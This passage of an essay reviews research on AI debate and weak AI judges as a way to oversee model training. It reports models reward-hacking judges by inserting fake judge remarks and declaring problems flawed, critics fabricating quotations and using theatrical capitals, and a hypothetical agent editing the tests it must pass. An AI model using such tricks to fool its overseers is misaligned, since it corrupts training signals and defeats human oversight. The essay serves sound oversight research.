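A different problem with the AI judges in the same study is that they probably had prior knowledge of many of the facts. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards the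 belief it had been given. In panels of three copies of Claude, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The questions limit what we can conclude from the study about expertise. No specialist checked the statements, and a single fact is enough to judge many of them. For example, anyone who remembers Concorde can reject the false statement about supersonic flight. Judging whether a treatment plan is safe usually takes several steps of reasoning, which may not fit in a hundred-word turn.

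### Comparing debate with a model's own answer

All these experiments gave the consultant an assigned answer that was wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have been right only 50% of the time. This makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate, because an ordinary chatbot gives its own best answer and is usually right more than half the time.

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo chose correctly 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. People who read debates were right 88% of the time, so a person who asked the model for the answer and believed it would probably have done better. The difference is larger for the scientific statements. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 85% on them before any debate, and people scored 59% after debate. Believing the model provides no training signal, but researchers should at least show what an oversight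 method adds when the judge already knows the model's honest answer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Confirmation bias*. Their baseline was open consultancy, and they told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Each question had two options and came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. They chose questions so that the model's own answer was right three times out of four.

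The first study had 192 participants from Prolific, who answered four questions each and spent about seven minutes on a question. Everyone first answered alone. Half of them then read two arguments by GPT-4, one for each option. All of them could then question GPT-3.5 as they liked before answering again.

| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People who only questioned the model | 69% |
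| People who first read arguments for both options | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The model did better than the people it was helping. The four-point difference between the two groups of people could have been due to chance, so Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage to showing both sides.

People who had read the arguments did move less toward the model's answer, though. They multiplied their odds on it by about three after the conversation, compared with about five for people who hadn't read them. When the model was wrong, the people who had read both arguments were more accurate, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss in accuracy when it was right. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, opposing arguments would be more useful for training than you would expect from the overall scores, because they increase the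 share of wrong answers that the overseer catches.

The debate format was also very limited. Each side made one argument and neither could reply to the other, so nobody had to defend a claim against an objection. The models date from 2023, so the study can't show how people would do with several rounds of debate between current models.

The second study gave people far more time but did not test debate. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning, and the answers were again right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check each answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Ten other people researched the questions without AI help and also averaged 73%, and two of them scored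 higher than all 106 people in the main study.

Poor guidance explains part of this. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert find the answer. But people who did their own research also became more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, even when each correct answer earned them a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A long answer contains many true claims, and each one a reader confirms may make the conclusion seem more likely to be correct.

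This could affect the form of debate that developers now use in training. In the warfarin example, the judge reads Alice's proposal before Bob's critique. A crowdworker who assumes that the model is usually right may already be leaning towards accepting the ibuprofen before Bob mentions bleeding.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the conversations from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model beat both the model and people alone. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success in the experiment could have come from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it would fail with a model that knows everything a crowdworker knows.

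In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its consultants also defended assigned statements.

### Experts as judges

None of these experiments selected physicians, lawyers or mathematicians to judge debates in their own field. The evidence on whether debate helps experts is therefore indirect, and most of it isn't about debate.

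In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers with medical or legal experience were not significantly more accurate than the others, with or without the research questions. But the analysis pooled all 48 questions, including some on subjects where medical experience wouldn't help, such as Lojban and contract law.

A judge's starting beliefs are another rough proxy for knowledge, and two studies found opposite patterns. In the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, people with a false general belief about the topic gained 24 points from debate, while those with a true one gained 9. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges with mainstream beliefs gained more. The first result would make sense if informed judges have less to learn. The second could arise if sceptics about vaccines or climate change hold their views too firmly for a short exchange to change their minds. People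 are less likely to hold views about supercomputers that firmly.

Help from a single critic is closer to what a professional reviewer would get. The bug-finding critic from Leike's team at OpenAI made no clear difference when people judged code with natural mistakes. Nobody answers such a critic, so if it invents a bug, the reviewer has to discover this alone, whereas in a debate the other player has a reason to point it out.

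Scale, the data supplier that helped create Humanity's Last Exam, uses a method it calls model debate to check answers written by people with PhDs. Two models first solve the problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's answer, they argue, and a third model decides whether the expert was right. The company reports that this caught 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. It hasn't published enough for outsiders to verify these figures.

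Scale's system only partly follows the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed. It has two debaters and a judge, but the debaters start from their own solutions, and Scale doesn't describe training them to win. The judge is also a model, so the system doesn't test whether a debate improves a human expert's verdict.

The experts come in at another point, while they are writing an answer. The system can warn them of possible mistakes and suggest how to proceed, based on a summary of the models' debate, but it never gives them the solution. According to Scale, 15% of contributors engaged with these suggestions, and 87% of those changed a wrong answer to a right one. That would be impressive help for people with doctorates, but the company doesn't describe a comparison group. The contributors who engaged may already have suspected a mistake, and the other 85% didn't benefit.

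The system also flagged more correct answers, by an average of 29 percentage points. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 expert answers are wrong. Catching 82% of them instead of 23% finds about 53 more errors, but flagging another 29% of the 910 correct answers adds about 264 false alarms. An expert would then have to review about five correct answers for each additional error found. Scale considers this worthwhile for selling clean data, but a developer who used the verdicts directly as reward would penalize many correct answers.

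A direct test with physicians would be fairly easy to design. They could judge a model's diagnoses in one of three conditions: seeing only the model's answer, seeing the answer and a defence of it, or seeing a debate. Everyone would get the same total time, so a debate would help only if it was worth the time it took to read. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85%, the researchers would need about 250 independent verdicts in each condition. At half an hour per verdict and $150 an hour, the 750 verdicts would cost about $56,000.

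The cases would need diagnoses that became certain later, as in the Boston emergency-room study, because a panel's opinion at the time could contain the same mistakes as the judges' verdicts. The model would also need to be wrong in enough of the cases. If it was right 95% of the time, 250 verdicts would include only about a dozen chances to catch an error.

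## Debate when the judge is a weaker AI model

A trial with 750 verdicts could show whether debate helps physicians, but training a model may require quick verdicts on tens of thousands of attempts. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind think it is hopelessly impractical for people to judge AI agents that work on one task for a long time. A single attempt can reach millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 50,000 attempts of that length would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 years of full-time work.

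They therefore expect the current generation of models to judge the next one during training. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, people judged at least some of the debates themselves.

If this forecast is right, an AI judge will oversee training instead of a crowdworker or an expert, and the gap that matters will be the difference in ability between that judge and the model being trained. That gap can appear whenever a developer trains a better model than the last one, even if thousands of people could still do the task better than either model.

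The DeepMind team wants accurate verdicts mainly because the effects of a wrong one may spread beyond the task being judged. Suppose a coding agent edits the tests its program is supposed to pass, and the judge rewards the result. If this happens often enough, the agent may learn that any way of getting reward is acceptable, and act on that well beyond coding. A critic that points out the edited tests could stop the judge from rewarding the agent.

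### The DeepMind training experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published the experiment that earlier sections discuss. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They used half for training and held back the other half for testing.

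They compared three sources of reward. In the baseline, plain RLAIF, the judge read Alice's solution and decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, it also read a short critique by Bob. In the third version, a program compared Alice's answer with the known one. The first two versions used the known answers only for measurement, to simulate a task without an answer key.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
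|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate scored 74.7, compared with 72.6 for the AI judge alone (the baseline) and 77.3 with known answers (the ceiling). Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between baseline and ceiling, or about 45% of the gap.

This percentage is uncertain because it relies on three baseline runs, four debate runs and only one run for the ceiling. If the ceiling run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower bound of its confidence interval, the same two points would be about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

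They care more about how the judge performed, and counted a fall in the Matthews correlation of its verdicts as reward hacking. The correlation fell in the baseline while the reward kept rising, but it stayed stable for much longer with debate.

As the baseline model, Alice learned crude tricks, such as inserting fake remarks from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, Alice's solutions did not show the same tricks late in training, though she still relied on shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

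A stable judge matters more than two points of accuracy because a developer without an answer key doesn't know when to stop training. The baseline's 72.6% is its peak accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues could find only by checking the known answers. After that peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer watching the reward would have kept training. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and stopping late did little harm. The table therefore makes the baseline look better than it would on a task without known answers, where nobody could stop plain RLAIF training at exactly the right moment.

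Debate took longer to reach its peak. The team made each training adjustment a quarter of its usual size to keep the game between the players stable, and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and in one solution she wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak, with or without Bob, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test. An instruction to be wrong is easier to train away than a learned habit of deception.

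### What the critics learned to do

In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Alice then received almost no reward whether she was right or wrong, so she had nothing to learn from, and accuracy collapsed.

The team therefore penalised critiques that went over a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, although with 150 Bob sometimes dominated again. The limit did not apply to his private reasoning. However, some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Bob could warn about ibuprofen and warfarin in two sentences, but he might need a page to show how three clauses in different contracts combine to cancel a sale.

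Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an honest adviser. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold and capitals to warn of catastrophic flaws.

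Kenton and colleagues compare Bob, the critic, to a highly motivated defence lawyer and don't regard his dishonesty as a failure in itself. Developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, so it is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as his pressure improves her answers. The researchers still found his theatrics worrying, because a judge that is swayed by capital letters may overlook a real objection.

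A smaller experiment in 2026 had more trouble with its critic. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Accuracy rose during debate training and ended between the levels reached by training with a judge that saw only one side and by training with known answers. But the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply.

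Solutions can become more accurate while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average reward. Suppose 80% of the solutions are right, and the judge approves 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Only 35% of its verdicts are correct, compared with 80% if it approved everything. But a right solution receives four times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training favours right solutions. This stops working if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects right and wrong solutions equally often.

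The MATH results shown come from a single random seed. The model was already good at these problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and problems that left more to learn. Accuracy rose in both experiments, but only the DeepMind experiment showed that debate protected the judge, and this required word limits.

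Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge, Flash Lite, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the model learned to fool this judge faster than it had the normal one. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice rebut the critique slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as in debates with the normal judge, where a rebuttal had made no difference.

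The transcripts were less encouraging. In debates before the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied in capital letters with accusations of her own. The rebuttal still seems to have helped, since the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

### When a critic improves a weak judge's verdicts

Earlier tests with AI judges had mixed results. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue about nine sets of questions before four judges, without training any of the models. Debate consistently beat consultancy when the consultant was assigned an answer to defend. When the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge.

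When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all compared with the judge answering alone. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, while Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate apparently helped only judges that were too weak to answer well alone but capable enough to use the debaters' arguments.

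The same study gave a more hopeful result for training. When the arguing model chose its own answer, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers after a debate than after open consultancy, but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A second copy of that model, acting as the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic could help only by improving the judge's reasoning.

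The metric for the judge was macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. For approvals, F1 combines the share of approved answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge approves. Macro-F1 averages this figure with the equivalent one for rejections. If 61% of answers are right, a judge who approves them all is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

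Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of the five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often. Approving fewer wrong answers is useful for training, because each such approval reinforces a mistake.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in all three successful pairings and in neither of the others. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In one unsuccessful pairing, between two sizes of OpenAI's open gpt-oss model, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed when it heard one side, and in 16% to 31% when a critic joined in. The study can't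 show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed together. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

In June 2026, the team's forum post *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics and reported five successes in eight pairings. In the table, "answer only" means the judge saw the solution without any further argument for it, the closest of their tests to plain RLAIF.

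| Task | Arguing model and judge | Accuracy, debate minus consultancy | Macro-F1, answer only | Macro-F1, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 points | 0.719 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | 0.621 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | 0.661 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | 0.641 | 0.690 |
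| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (may be chance) | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (may be chance) | 0.789 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (may be chance) | 0.729 | 0.739 |

The last two columns make debate look less widely useful than five successes in eight pairings would suggest. Compared with a judge that saw only the answer, debate was ahead by 5 to 19 points in four pairings, about level in three and behind in one. The gpt-oss pairing in mathematics counts as a success only because one-sided argument made the judge worse and debate brought it back to where it had started, so a developer who uses plain RLAIF would have gained nothing from debate there.

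A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because a critic makes the judge approve and reject more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied with another measure, Youden's J, which is s + c − 1 in the notation used earlier for an overseer, where s is the share of right answers approved and c is the share of wrong ones caught. It is zero for any judge who guesses, however often the judge approves. Debate's lead remained significant on this measure in all five successes.

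The commenter also called the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the solution and nobody had trained it to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version wasn't adversarial. Their results show that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but not how well the judge would do against a critic like Bob after thousands of rounds of training.

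They also concluded that the judge often seems to accept the critic's opinion without checking it. In programming, the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall (roughly, the share of answers it labelled correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap must come from question difficulty, because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions. But the gap still weakens the claim that judges in the successful pairings were checking the critic's opinion.

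Having a critic may matter more than training it. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by having a model write many solutions and selecting the ones that the judge scored highest. On programming and formal proofs, stronger selection on the judge's score made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this problem, but selecting the most damaging of ten critiques, to imitate training the critic, made no clear difference. If this held in real training, a developer could use a fixed critic and avoid teaching it to manipulate the judge.

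The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and selecting among existing answers can't reveal a trick a model would learn over thousands of problems. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic.

### Debate before the best experts fail

The DeepMind experiment is a counterexample to the claim that debate has no use until models surpass the best experts. Plenty of mathematicians could have marked these competition answers correctly, but that made no difference because they took no part in training. The overseer was Flash Lite, which was weak enough that the model learned to fool it. A critic reduced the damage.

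No major laboratory seems to have said publicly that it uses debate to train a released model. Kenton and colleagues describe such training as something they expect in the future, and Arcadia Alignment says that laboratories are increasingly likely to train against debate protocols. The nearest commercial use may be the answer-checking system in Scale AI's *Building autoraters for expert level reasoning data*, but that system doesn't supply the training reward.

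### Using a better judge instead

If the trouble comes from a weak judge, a developer could look for a stronger one before adding a second player. The MATH experiment supports this. When the researchers replaced the Llama judge with the same Qwen model that was solving the problems, the judge's verdicts were nearly perfect at the start of training. With this judge, debate, one-sided argument and known answers gave about the same accuracy on these fairly easy problems.

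The findings of Elasky and colleagues support the same conclusion. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's score, so a developer could apparently have used the critic's opinion as the reward without a judge.

One reason not to make the critic the judge is that it is a copy of the model in training, and a developer may trust an older model more if its behaviour is well understood. Another is that a stronger judge would still be fixed, and the DeepMind team suspects that hard enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Their evidence for this is limited, because every judge they tried was Flash Lite, either normal or weakened. Training exploited the weakened one sooner, so a stronger judge might well last longer, perhaps for as long as a developer needs.

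A developer could also train the judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* recommends training the judge in debate experiments on exactly the quantity the debate is meant to produce. In its 2023 debate research, Anthropic trained the judge extensively on questions whose answers the experimenters knew.

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that this could work. They froze Alice and used known answers to train Bob. When they rewarded him for saying correctly whether her solution was right, he learned to do so reasonably well, even on problems held back from training. When they rewarded him for convincing Flash Lite of the truth, he improved only slowly. Bob could recognise the right verdict but struggled to get a weaker judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or judged inconsistently.

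Changes to the judge's task that took fewer resources than debate did not work. When Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than before. They also made Alice write in short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time, but Alice's accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. None of their comparisons used debate's extra resources for a stronger judge instead, so they don't show whether that would have worked better than debate.

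### Tasks with no known answer

All the training results here come from mathematics problems with known answers, where a developer does not need debate. Debate has not been tested as a training method on the open-ended tasks it is meant for.

Kenton and colleagues think such tasks could be harder for the judge. Even a weak model can often check whether an arithmetic claim is true, but flattery and plausible argument are harder to tell from good reasoning when the question is whether a plan is wise. On the other hand, a judge could reject a research plan for a single faulty step, which a critic can point out. The mathematics judge couldn't do this because only the final answer counted.

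Another of their results suggests that mistakes on a few tasks could do wide damage. When they trained models on only a fifth of the usual problems, the model that learned from known answers did much worse on new problems, but the skill of pleasing the judge transferred more easily. Their explanation is that a trick which fools the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills apply to particular kinds of problem. A model could therefore learn a trick on vague tasks and use it wherever the same judge supplies the reward.

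The judge and the model in training were also closely related in every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested. Related models may be unusually good at interpreting each other's arguments, which would make debate look more effective than it would be with other judges. They may also miss the same errors, in which case the critic would not point out the ones the judge overlooks.

### Who checks the AI judge

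Kenton and colleagues could tell that their judge was getting worse only because they had the correct answers. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, gives a similar warning about systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. He trained models on easily computed stand-ins for what AI judges look for, and many learned to copy passages from the documents. Copying often made their answers less accurate, but an AI judge without reference answers would have rated them as highly faithful. He recommends auditing a judge's scores before using them in training.

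For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest that the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge, which takes no part in training, could be used instead. This would work in an experiment with small models, but a laboratory training its most capable model has no more powerful judge. Even if it had one, somebody would have to check that the stronger judge was right.

Human verdicts are therefore still needed, though far fewer of them. An auditor needs about 385 wrong answers to estimate, within five percentage points, the share that a judge catches. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the auditor would have to check about 1,900 outputs to find that many. If each check takes half an hour of an expert's time, at $75, the audit would cost about $144,000. The developer would have to repeat it as training changed the model's outputs.

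That price is for short answers. If each output were an agent's million-token record, reading 1,900 of them would take 95,000 hours and cost over $14 million at the same hourly rate. The auditors would probably need AI help to find the important parts, and somebody would have to test that help too.

The auditors also have to catch errors that the judge misses. Crowdworkers would probably approve many of the same convincing wrong answers as the judge, which would make it look more reliable than it is.
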